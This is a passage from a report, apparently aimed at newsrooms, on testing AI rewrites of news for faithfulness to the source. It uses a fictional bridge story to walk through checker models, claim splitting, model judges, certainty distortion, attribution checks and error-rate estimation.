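Every step of this method can fail. For example, a summary of an article about the band Twisted Sister contained the sentence "The band will perform two shows." The program generated a question about who would perform two shows, then wrongly classified it as unanswerable from the article. The method was also slow. Laban and colleagues measured two earlier versions at 23 and 34 articles a minute.

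A language model can now write and answer the questions. Gilhuly and Shahzad had GPT-3.5 Turbo write questions with yes-or-no answers, which are easier to compare. For the flawed rewrite, the results might look like this:

| Question | Answer from source | Answer from rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the council vote on Tuesday? | yes | yes | agreement |
| Was the vote 8–3? | no | yes | contradiction |
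| Did steel prices push up the cost? | unknown | yes | addition |
| Was the 2024 estimate £9.8m? | yes | unknown | omission |

GPT-3.5 Turbo at first tended to write only questions with the answer "yes", so the researchers had it write an answer key along with the questions. The key also helps identify unreliable results, because if the model's answer from the rewrite differs from the key, either the question or the answer is faulty. But the key can't reveal errors that the questions don't cover.

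### Checkers trained for the job

AlignScore, the automatic checker behind several results earlier in this report, is a 355-million-parameter model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task. It splits the source into pieces of about 350 tokens and scores each sentence of the rewrite against every piece. Like the method in *SummaC*, it takes the highest score for each sentence and averages those scores.

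AlignScore, a model that scores how well a source supports a claim, can be erratic with details that matter in news, such as names and numbers. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) tested it on a passage about mountains that reach "about 2,000 ft". A sentence with the same figure scored 0.98, but the score fell to 0.02 when they removed the comma. In another example, misspelling Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.97. They then trained a new version on about a tenth as much data, after removing poor examples and adding ones with altered names and numbers. The new version gave 0.86 to the sentence without the comma and 0.44 to the one with the misspelt name.

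*MiniCheck* (2024) dealt with facts that depend on several sentences. To make training examples, GPT-4 took each fact in a claim and wrote two sentences that supported it only when read together. It then wrote a document containing both, and another document that left one out. The claim and most of the wording could stay the same while the correct verdict changed, so the model had to learn to combine evidence. The paper compared the main methods on about 13,000 claims:

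| Method | Balanced accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| *SummaC*, averaged best matches | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| *QAFactEval* | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| *MiniCheck*, largest version | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the strongest specialised checker with published results, and it also explains its verdicts. The researchers took correctly labelled public examples and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write a verdict and an explanation for each. They discarded examples where the verdict was wrong, where the explanation did not help a model reach the right label, or where the example did little to improve results on a varied set of other cases. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for each correct verdict and another if its explanation led a copy of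 Llama without this training to the correct verdict.

The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. They can't be compared with those in the previous table because they use a different measure and cleaned test labels.

| Checker | Average of 12 tasks | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FaithLens* | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 | $0.10 |
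| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 72.7 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 86.8 | 76.8 | $1.20 |
| *MiniCheck*, 7-billion version | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 | not given |

*FaithLens* beat GPT-5.2 on one news collection and lost to it on the other. The news summaries came from old models, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of today's models, and GPT-5.2 is a year old. No direct successor to *FaithLens* seems to have appeared in 2026.

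An explanation helps an editor find the problem. When people compared 120 explanations for helpfulness, they preferred those from *FaithLens* in 43% of cases and those from GPT-4o in 13%. But in their main test of explanations, Si and colleagues scored only those that came with a correct verdict, and an editor also needs to know how convincing the explanations are when the verdict is wrong. *FaithLens* also gives only two verdicts, so it does not separate claims the source doesn't mention from claims the source contradicts.

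### Splitting the rewrite into claims

A sentence can be partly right, so many checkers first break it into claims. *FActScore* (2023) made this approach popular for checking biographies. Its score is

supported claims / all claims.

The splitting prompt has to tell the model to keep every detail that could make a claim true or false. The one in *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on summarizing conversations, tells the model to preserve times, quantities, negations, comparisons, conditions and causes, and not to add anything from its own knowledge. The prompt in *LOOMSUM* (2026) adds a useful rule that a claim can span several sentences if a phrase such as "this increase" or "as a result" connects them, because the connection is itself a claim.

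Here are the claims in the flawed version of the bridge story:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Harbour Street bridge is to shut. | supported |
| The closure will last 18 months. | **not in source** |
| The council voted on the closure on Tuesday. | supported |
| The vote was 8–3. | **contradicted** |
| The bridge has nine supports. | supported |
| Engineers said corrosion had weakened two of the supports. | **not in source** |
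| Repairs to the bridge are expected to cost £12.4m. | supported |
| The expected cost is a third more than the 2024 estimate. | **contradicted** |
| Higher steel prices caused the rise since the 2024 estimate. | **not in source** |
| Ana Reis is the chief engineer. | supported |
| Reis said, "We may need a full replacement." | **not in source** |

The source supports 5 of the 11 claims, or 45%. This score depends partly on how finely the model splits the text. If the model also listed "There is a bridge called Harbour Street bridge", "There was an estimate in 2024" and "Ana Reis commented", the score would rise to 8 out of 14, or 57%, even though the rewrite had not changed.

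Splitting claims does little to improve accuracy. In the *MiniCheck* tests, it raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points but doubled the cost, and it made the best *MiniCheck* model slightly worse. It raised *FaithLens*'s score by 0.2 points. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three ways of splitting short claims with checking each claim whole, and checking whole claims worked best overall. With the largest model tested, the F1 score was 86.2 for whole claims and between 81.1 and 85.9 for split ones.

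One reason is that splitting text into claims introduces errors. Take the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A program that reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" changes its meaning, and a checker may then reject a correct sentence. Using a language model as the judge, Liu and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the claims from one such program did not follow from the original text. Their own system, which attaches dates, places and other conditions to each claim as labels, reduced the figure to 1.5%.

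The opposite mistake is worse for a newsroom, because a false sentence can pass the check when it is split into true claims. The program would split "Repairs to the two supports that may be weakened are expected to cost £12.4m" into "Two supports may be weakened" and "Repairs are expected to cost £12.4m". The source supports both claims, so the check misses that the model wrongly joined them, which is a typical error when models shorten text.

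Splitting a sentence into separate claims is useful mainly because it shows an editor which part is wrong. A newsroom could therefore check each whole sentence first, then its claims, and flag the sentence if it fails either check.

### Model judges

A general-purpose model can also act as the checker, sometimes by scoring the summary. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) prompts a model to analyse a summary in detail, then score it from 1 to 5 for completeness, accuracy, conciseness and coherence, and give an overall score. These scores can help a developer compare two systems, but they are much less useful to an editor, who can't tell from a 4 for accuracy whether the error is an oddly rounded number or a crime attributed to the wrong person.

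A judge that labels each claim and shows its evidence is more useful. A prompt for the bridge story might say:

> Compare each claim with the source. Use only the source, even if you know that the claim is true.
>
> SUPPORTED: every part of the claim is stated in the source or follows from it. Copy the words that support it.
>
> CONTRADICTED: the source conflicts with at least one part of the claim. Copy the conflicting words.
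>
> NOT IN SOURCE: the source neither supports nor contradicts some part of the claim. Name that part.
>
> Treat a claim that is more certain or more exact than the source as NOT IN SOURCE.

A program should confirm that the copied words are in the source, since judges sometimes misquote it. If they aren't, the claim should go to an editor, whatever the judge's verdict. Even with the last line of the prompt, judges can miss a changed qualifier, so hedges need a separate check.

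Examples may make a judge more consistent. FaithJudge, a system described in *GSAR* (2026), gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. A newsroom could do the same with errors from its own rewrites, which would also give the judge examples of how the newsroom's rule on background knowledge applies.

Cost used to be the main argument against model judges. At the price Si and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2, each check costs about 1.3 cents, so checking the 11 claims in the bridge story would cost about 14 cents. A newsroom can afford that for every story it publishes. A company that summarizes millions of pages, or trains a model on a checker's score, has much more reason to use a small checker.

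An alternative is to generate several rewrites and flag whatever differs between them. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that such methods take several times as much computation as generating one text. They also miss any error that the model repeats in every rewrite.

### Why the worst claim should decide

If a longer rewrite contains 20 claims and the source supports 19, it scores 95% whether the remaining claim gives the wrong day for a meeting or names the wrong person as a murder suspect. The *SummaC* example has the same problem. Its three sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the average of 0.67 doesn't show that one sentence has almost no support.

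Averages remain common. *HalluScan* (2026) calculates its entailment score as one minus the average probability that the evidence supports each claim. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists equal importance for every fact among the assumptions of the original *FActScore*. An average is reasonable for comparing two models over thousands of rewrites, but the decision to publish one story should rest on its worst claim:

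score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ),

where each s is the checker's score for one claim.

Some evidence seems to favour averaging the sentence scores over taking the lowest. On the tests in *SummaC*, averaging gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 68.8% for the lowest score. This may be because the lowest score is more sensitive to the checker's mistakes, or because the human labels were too lenient. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) investigated the second explanation by having five models judge the sentences of summaries that people had labelled as a whole. On two of four collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than the lowest verdict for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

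The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful even though either all five models had flagged the same sentence or each had flagged at least one. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. In a sample of them, one annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. People apparently accept a summary when most of it is right, so a checker that overlooks the same errors can agree with them more often.

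False alarms are still a concern. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of faithful claims and these mistakes are independent, a perfect rewrite with 20 claims has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Rejecting every flagged rewrite would therefore discard most of the good ones. A flag should instead hold the story until a stronger checker or an editor has compared that claim with the source. This lets the editor clear false alarms quickly and prevents a high average score from hiding a serious error.

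### How much of the source the checker reads

Evidence for a claim may be spread over several sentences, and the checker has to read them together. *MiniCheck* gives an example from a television discussion about airline delays. One speaker reports the airlines' argument that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. Another replies, "Weather, I understand", but says the airlines should sort out their labour problems. A summary of the discussion wrongly says that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To find the mistake, a checker has to connect the second speaker's reply to the argument the first speaker reported.

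Cutting a long source into pieces makes claims harder to check. The evidence for a claim may be split between pieces, which causes the check to flag a supported claim as unsupported. Overlapping the pieces by a few sentences helps when the evidence is close together, but not when it is pages apart.

Keeping only the best match can also hide a contradiction elsewhere in the source. Suppose a long version of the bridge story gives the vote as 7–4 near the top and ends with a correction: "The council later said the vote was 7–3." A rewrite that gives the vote as 7–4 scores high against the first piece, and the contradiction in the last piece doesn't affect the score. A checker that splits the source should look for the strongest contradiction as well as the strongest support. Current language models can read an ordinary news story whole, so a newsroom only needs to split very long sources, such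 as court judgments and official reports.

### True statements that the source does not make

Model judges have the most trouble detecting unsupported additions that are true. For example, if a rewrite adds that the council is Labour-run, a judge that has already learned this may accept it without finding it in the source.

Some systems are designed to accept claims that the source doesn't support if other evidence does. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes tests that check each claim against both the source document and web pages. This makes sense for measuring factuality, but not for measuring faithfulness to the source. If a web page attributed the rise in the bridge's repair costs to steel prices, the invented explanation would count as supported, and the score wouldn't show whether the model had kept to the reporter's story. Laban and colleagues instead treat even accurate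 additions as inconsistent with the source.

Before relying on a published score, a newsroom should find out which evidence the checker was allowed to use. The newsroom's own checker should see only the source. It also helps to require a quotation for every supported claim, because a checker relying on memory will have no passage to quote. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) presents a checker that must trace each claim back to the supplied text.

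### Checking for omissions

All of these checks start from the rewrite, so they can't find what it leaves out. A model could even improve its score by writing less, as *FActScore* acknowledges. Consider this short version of the bridge story:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close Harbour Street bridge for about 18 months. Repairs are expected to cost £12.4m.

The source supports every claim, so the score is 100%. To find omissions, the checker has to list the facts in the source, then test whether the rewrite supports each one. The same tools can do both jobs. *MaxIM* (2026) uses one prompt to split both summaries and pieces of the source into claims. *QuestEval* (2021), an older question-answering method, allows the reply "unanswerable", which shows when a summary lacks the answer to a question about the source.

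| Fact in the source | In the short version? | Is the omission a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge. | yes | |
| The vote was 7–4. | no | not in a brief item |
| The closure is for about 18 months. | yes | |
| Engineers said corrosion may have weakened two of nine supports. | no | **yes:** readers don't learn about the possible damage |
| Repairs are expected to cost £12.4m. | yes | |
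| The 2024 estimate was £9.8m. | no | not in a brief item |
| Reis cannot rule out a full replacement. | no | **yes:** £12.4m may not be the final cost |

The short version includes three of the seven facts, or 43%. That percentage is even less useful than the share of supported claims, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. A better method is for the reporter or editor to mark the essential facts before the model writes. The checker then flags the rewrite if any are missing. If a model drafts the list, the prompt should ask specifically for facts that limit or explain others. In the story about extreme weather, an ordinary list of key facts might have included the 219 events but missed that only 29 of them had enough data.

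Checking in both directions also catches some changes in certainty that one check alone would miss. "The council may close the bridge" passes the first check under a lenient rule, but it fails the reverse check because "may close" does not entail that the council voted for closure. Only the first check finds the error in "corrosion had weakened two supports", because this rewrite entails the weaker statement in the source and so can pass the reverse check.

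## Checking certainty, qualifications and attribution

A rewrite can get every name, number and quotation right and still mislead. Here is another fictional version of the bridge story:

> The council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close Harbour Street bridge for 18 months. Corrosion weakened two of its nine supports. Repairs will cost £12.4m, up from a 2024 estimate of £9.8m. "We cannot rule out a full replacement," chief engineer Ana Reis admitted.

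This version drops "about", "may have", "are expected to" and "engineers said". It also changes "said" to "admitted", which suggests that Reis had been hiding something. The number check would flag only the missing "about".

### Measuring a change in certainty

*Certainty distortion* is a change in how firmly a text states a claim, in either direction. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define it with a function c(x), the certainty that a text x expresses on a scale from 0 to 1. For one source and its rewrite, the difference is

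δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

For a whole set of rewrites, the certainty distortion (CD) is the share in which δ is not zero:

CD = CD↑ + CD↓,

where CD↑ is the share of rewrites that are more certain than their source and CD↓ is the share that are less certain. Keeping the two shares separate matters because the average of δ could be zero even if every rewrite had changed. But CD counts a slight shift the same as a large one, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that most rewrites are badly wrong.

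Nobody can measure c(x) directly. Earlier programs gave each text its own score, and the scores bunched together near the top. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts side by side:

1. The prompt labels the texts A and B, without revealing which is the original.
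2. The model considers the words that signal certainty in each text. It then chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".
3. The software asks again with the texts in the opposite order.
4. If both answers favour the same text, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

The second run is worth its cost. Depending on the model and task, the two runs conflicted for 7–18% of the scientific sentences.

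The researchers tested an early version of this judge on sentences that other models had edited to be more certain, less certain or equally certain. It recognised 91 of 100 increases and 99 of 100 decreases. But it reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so some of the distortions it reports in real rewrites are probably false alarms.

They then compared the judge with 129 people, who each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. People agreed with each other only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge can therefore reasonably replace one reader, and it is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of sentences. It is much less reliable on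 any single sentence, where a second reader might well disagree.

### How often models change certainty

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers. One prompt asked for a paraphrase, and the other asked the model to rewrite the finding as a New York Times journalist would. The last column covers both tasks.

| Model | Paraphrases with changed certainty | Newspaper rewrites with changed certainty | Increases for each decrease |
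|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 |

Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two did each about equally often. When writing in newspaper style, Claude and Gemini tended to open with phrases such as "Researchers have" and to use stronger verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "We find" and changed certainty least often.

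Some of the changes are small. In one finding, a strong social media presence "may be" more important to a model's career than a contract with a top agency, and the rewrite changed this to "can matter more". Other changes are much larger. One rewrite replaced the opening "To the best of our knowledge" with "A notable breakthrough has been achieved".

The models were most likely to remove hedges from the least certain findings, where hedges mattered most. Among the least certain quarter of the findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75%. Among the most certain quarter, the same models lowered the certainty of 20–50%.

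The prompt probably made the paraphrases worse, because its instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source led models to replace hedges they could have kept. A newsroom that wants fresh wording can exempt words such as "may" and "about" from that instruction.

The same judge found changed certainty in only 23.9% of the sentences that journalists had published about these findings. The comparison is not controlled, because the journalists could draw on the whole paper and had other aims besides preserving one sentence. The figure also probably understates how often journalists change certainty, because the researchers used only findings whose published version people had already rated as a close match. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the models were doing more than imitating ordinary science news.

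#### Larger models and longer texts

The larger Claude and Gemini models changed certainty less often. On newspaper rewrites, the share with changed certainty fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between the two Gemini models tested. But the full GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46.1% of its rewrites, slightly more than the nano version. It made 15.1% of its rewrites more certain, which leaves about 31% that became less certain. An editor who looked only for exaggeration would therefore miss about two-thirds of its changes. All three companies have since released stronger models, and these figures may not apply to the newer ones.

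Models changed certainty less often in 800 sentences from radiology reports, doing so in 24–38% of paraphrases and 13–27% of simplified versions. Repeated rewriting had more effect on these sentences than on scientific findings, where most of the change came in the first rewrite. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges per hundred words, so there were more for the models to remove. Early reports of crimes and disasters also contain many hedges, and they may be at similar risk if they pass through several models.

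When the models worked on 500 full paper abstracts, 15–25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These rates are lower than for single sentences, but the researchers had not validated this version of the judge against human ratings.

Certainty can also change when a claim becomes too general. Researchers writing for the technology site Stuff (2025) examined nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific work. Some models overgeneralised in up to 73% of their summaries, for example by changing "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". The models did this nearly five times as often as human experts. The bridge story would be overgeneralised if a model turned the finding of one inspection into "the town's bridges are corroding".

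None of these experiments used general news. News about politics, crime and business has its own hedges, such as "alleged" and "expected", and nobody seems to have measured how often current models drop them.

### What instructions can and can't do

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to the prompts for scientific findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 64.3% to 41.9% in newspaper rewrites and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases.

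The first two instructions reduced overstated and understated certainty in roughly equal proportion. The third mostly balanced the two kinds of error. Over all three steps, the share of paraphrases more certain than the source fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share less certain fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%. About four in ten rewrites still had the wrong level of certainty. Setting the temperature to zero made distortion more common.

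A more detailed prompt had a similar effect on medical text. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three models 1,200 clinical documents and tracked expressions such as "possible pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia". In the more detailed prompt, they told the models to use only the source, add no diagnoses and keep hedged statements hedged. The table covers only conditions that the model mentioned.

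| Task | Level of certainty kept, basic prompt | Level of certainty kept, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for another clinician | 43–46% | 56–63% |
| Plain-language version for the patient | 34–39% | 43–48% |

With the basic prompt, about two in five conditions lost the expression altogether and became plain statements. The plain-language version, which is closer to journalism, was the less faithful of the two. These rates don't describe hedges alone, because over a third of the expressions ruled a condition out. Two reviewers also found that the extraction program had identified about 82% of a sample correctly.

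Two other results from this experiment support a separate check. BERTScore was around 82% under every prompt, so it did not reflect that one set of texts had kept far more of the doctors' caution than another. And when Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain an expression was, it chose the right level out of five 78% of the time, so a model can often recognise a hedge that it would drop while writing. Gemini had most trouble with "possible", which it confused with neighbouring levels, so a check should use a few broad levels.

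### Why a judge may approve a stronger claim

A changed qualifier is easy to see when the text around it is identical. Earlier studies, including *Epistemic Erosion* (2026), found that models change the level of certainty in clinical, legal and scientific writing. Kaliutau (2026) built on these findings in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, asking whether a model judge would notice the change when the rest of the passage had changed too.

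Kaliutau took 80 passages and planted one change in each. Forty changes affected words such as "may", 29 affected a frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 affected precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent"). Gemma 4 31B then reworded the rest of each passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four judges decided whether each version preserved the original meaning, so approving an altered passage was always a mistake.

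| Judge | Approved with only the planted change | Approved with the rest reworded | Approved when the judge had a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Among passages with a valid answer under both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. Adding a checklist to the judge's prompt then cut them by 24 to 76 points. The increase is worrying for newsrooms that rely on a simple "does this keep the meaning?" prompt, because a real rewrite rewords nearly every sentence.

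Sometimes the judge identified the change but approved the passage anyway. One source began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the passage when this was the only change. When the rest of the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek approved it, describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded passage because of that word.

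Judges using the checklist had to examine every claim, qualification, negation, frequency and cause, as well as how widely each claim applied and whether it was stated as possible or necessary. They also had to fail any rewrite that changed the certainty of a claim, even if the gist was the same. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stricter definition of failure rather than closer reading. Either way, the checklist helps an editor as long as the judge's definition of failure matches the newsroom's.

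The experiment has limitations. One model did all the rewriting, and one annotator chose the passages and the planted changes. A review of 24 rewrites found another possible change of meaning in 20 of them, so the judges may have rejected some passages for reasons other than the planted change. More importantly for a newsroom, the test included no correct full-length paraphrases, so it can't show how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. It may reject some. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which the only change was a heading, compared with 4 of 78 without it.

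### Exaggeration that is already in the source

People strengthen claims too, often before a journalist starts writing. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading UK universities with the research papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. It ranked causal wording on a seven-step scale, whose upper steps run from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases".

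For studies that had found only a correlation, 33% of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When the press release exaggerated, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with press releases from 2014 and 2015 and got almost the same result (82% and 16%). Neither study proves that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since an exciting topic could have led both press officers and journalists to overstate the findings. Exaggerated press releases did not get significantly more coverage in either study. The same group's later paper, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), suggests that the habit can change.

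These percentages cover only causal claims and come from comparing the main claims of whole documents, so they aren't comparable to those for language models. But a faithful rewrite of a press release repeats any exaggeration in it, so an editor handling research news should also check the main claim against the paper.

The scale is also finer than readers need. According to Bratton and colleagues, earlier research found that readers did not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might". Swapping one of these for another is a small fault, but a rewrite that changes any of them to "increases" should not be published.

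### Checking the bridge story

As a simple first check, a program can use a word list to find hedges in the source, such as "may", "likely", "about" and "alleged", and flag any sentence in the rewrite that has lost one. Du and colleagues collected 91 expressions for medical text, and a newsroom could build its own list from past stories. The list should group equivalents, or the program will flag "roughly" whenever it replaces "about". The program won't find every change, because certainty also depends on verbs, tense and who is speaking.

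The program or editor should keep a separate record of attribution, noting for each claim in the source who made it, which verb introduces it and where the attributed part ends. The end point matters when a model joins sentences. For example, "Engineers said corrosion may have weakened two supports and repairs would cost £12.4m" attributes the cost estimate to the engineers, although the source doesn't attribute it to anyone.

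Hagar and colleagues suggest that journalists also ask whether a document makes an argument or only mentions the topic, and whether its text supports what the rewrite implies about its purpose or audience. These questions matter most when the source is a court filing or report, which a model may describe in its own words.

The remaining comparisons fit in a short checklist. An editor can work through it with the source beside the rewrite, or put the first column into a judge's prompt with an instruction to fail any sentence that differs. Here it is for the version at the start of this section:

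| What to compare | Source | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, likely or certain | corrosion "may have weakened" two supports | corrosion "weakened" two supports | **flag:** more certain |
| Forecast or fact | repairs "are expected to cost" £12.4m | repairs "will cost" £12.4m | **flag:** more certain |
| Approximate or exact | "about 18 months" | "18 months" | **flag:** more exact |
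| Decision or proposal | the council "voted" to close the bridge | the council "voted" to close the bridge | match |
| Some or all, sometimes or always | two of nine supports | two of nine supports | match |
| Cause of the higher cost | none | none | match |
| Negations and conditions | "cannot rule out" | "cannot rule out" | match |
| Who makes the claim about corrosion | engineers | nobody | **flag:** attribution lost |
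| Verb that introduces the quotation | "said" | "admitted" | **flag:** implies reluctance |

The headline needs the same check, because it has the least room for a hedge. In the source, "may" applies to the weakening and not to the corrosion, so "Corroded bridge to close" is defensible but "Weakened bridge to close" is wrong. "Bridge to close over corrosion fears" adds an emotion and a reason for the vote that are not in the source, even though it looks more careful. If there is no space for "may", the headline can leave out the damage, as in "Council votes to close Harbour Street bridge".

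## Testing the checks and measuring the error rate

A newsroom that runs all of these checks still doesn't know how many errors they miss or how many good rewrites they delay. Reading a few examples and picking the tool that seems best doesn't measure either number. In Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*, Florent Daudens of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, says, "You're really only evaluating a stylistic preference."

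Many studies look at how journalists use AI, but few look at how to evaluate the tools, according to *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026), a review for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation. The review therefore starts with methods from other fields. In a note, CNTI's director adds that no one set of criteria works for every use, and asks how newsrooms should adjust their tests as models change. Rewriting is one of the easier uses to test, because every rewrite can be compared with its source.

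### Building a test set

The first step is to draw a random sample of real rewrites, made with the model, prompt and kinds of story that the newsroom actually uses. People who haven't seen the checker's verdicts compare each rewrite with its source. They label it "bad" if it contains at least one error under the newsroom's own rule, and "good" if it contains none. The checker then judges the same rewrites, which gives two figures:

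- *Sensitivity* is the share of bad rewrites that the checker flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of good rewrites that it lets through.

A random sample measures specificity better than sensitivity, because most rewrites are good. If 7% are bad, a sample of 500 contains about 35 bad ones, and a sensitivity of 80% measured on them could be off by about 13 points either way. To get more bad examples, the newsroom can plant errors in rewrites that people have found correct, one per copy. It should also make harmless changes to see whether the checker raises false alarms.

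| Change to a correct rewrite | Example from the bridge story | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | an 8–3 vote | flag |
| Lost hedge | corrosion "weakened" two supports | flag |
| Facts joined wrongly | "£12.4m to repair two supports" | flag |
| Addition that happens to be true | "the Labour-run council" | flag |
| New wording | "by seven votes to four" | pass |
| Negation turned around | Reis said a full replacement was still possible | pass |

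The test set should include true additions because judges find them so hard. Qi and colleagues built 1,336 test summaries in three roughly equal groups: correct, with a true addition, and with a false addition. GPT-4o got an F1 score of 46 out of 100 when sorting them into these groups, compared with 32 for guessing. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a test set with only false additions would have hidden most of its difficulty with the task.

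Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones, as they were for the checker that Harary and colleagues trained. The newsroom should plant its errors in fully reworded text, because Kaliutau's judges did much worse on that kind of text.

It also helps to measure sensitivity for each type of error and weight the types by how often they appear in the random sample. Suppose a checker catches 95% of wrong numbers and 50% of lost hedges. If two-thirds of the real errors are lost hedges and the rest are wrong numbers, its overall sensitivity is 65%, regardless of the mix of errors in the test set.

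The test set stays useful as long as the newsroom keeps it private, because a model trained on it would score misleadingly well. The newsroom should rerun the test whenever it changes the prompt or the checker, or a supplier updates the model. A new rewriting model may make different mistakes, so the newsroom should also draw a fresh random sample when it adopts one.

### From flags to an error rate

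Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.93 flags 120 of 1,000 rewrites. It would be wrong to report an error rate of 12%, because some flags are false alarms and some bad rewrites have no flag. If p is the share of rewrites that are bad, then

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the bad rewrites that the checker catches and the second is the good ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

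p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives (0.12 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.73, or 6.8%. The rounded counts, which don't add up exactly, are:

| | Bad | Good | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 866 | 880 |
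| All | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

More than half of the checker's flags are false alarms, even though it passes 93% of good rewrites. Good rewrites outnumber bad ones by nearly 14 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 7% of them produces many false alarms.

The same imbalance makes ordinary accuracy a poor measure. A program that never flagged anything would judge 93% of these rewrites correctly, but its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 50%. The checker in the example has a balanced accuracy of 86.5%.

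The estimate of 68 bad rewrites depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated bad rewrites per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 0 |
| 91% | 42 |
| 92% | 56 |
| **93%** | **68** |
| 94% | 81 |
| 95% | 93 |

Changing the specificity by two points either way moves the estimate between 42 and 93. Sensitivity matters much less, since changing it by ten points either way only moves the estimate between 60 and 79. If the specificity is below 88%, the formula gives a negative number, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

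Few newsrooms could measure specificity precisely enough for this. With 100 good rewrites, a measured 93% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so there could be anywhere from no bad rewrites to about 130 per 1,000. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 2,500 good rewrites. The figures also have to come from the same kind of material, so a specificity measured on council stories may not hold for court reports.

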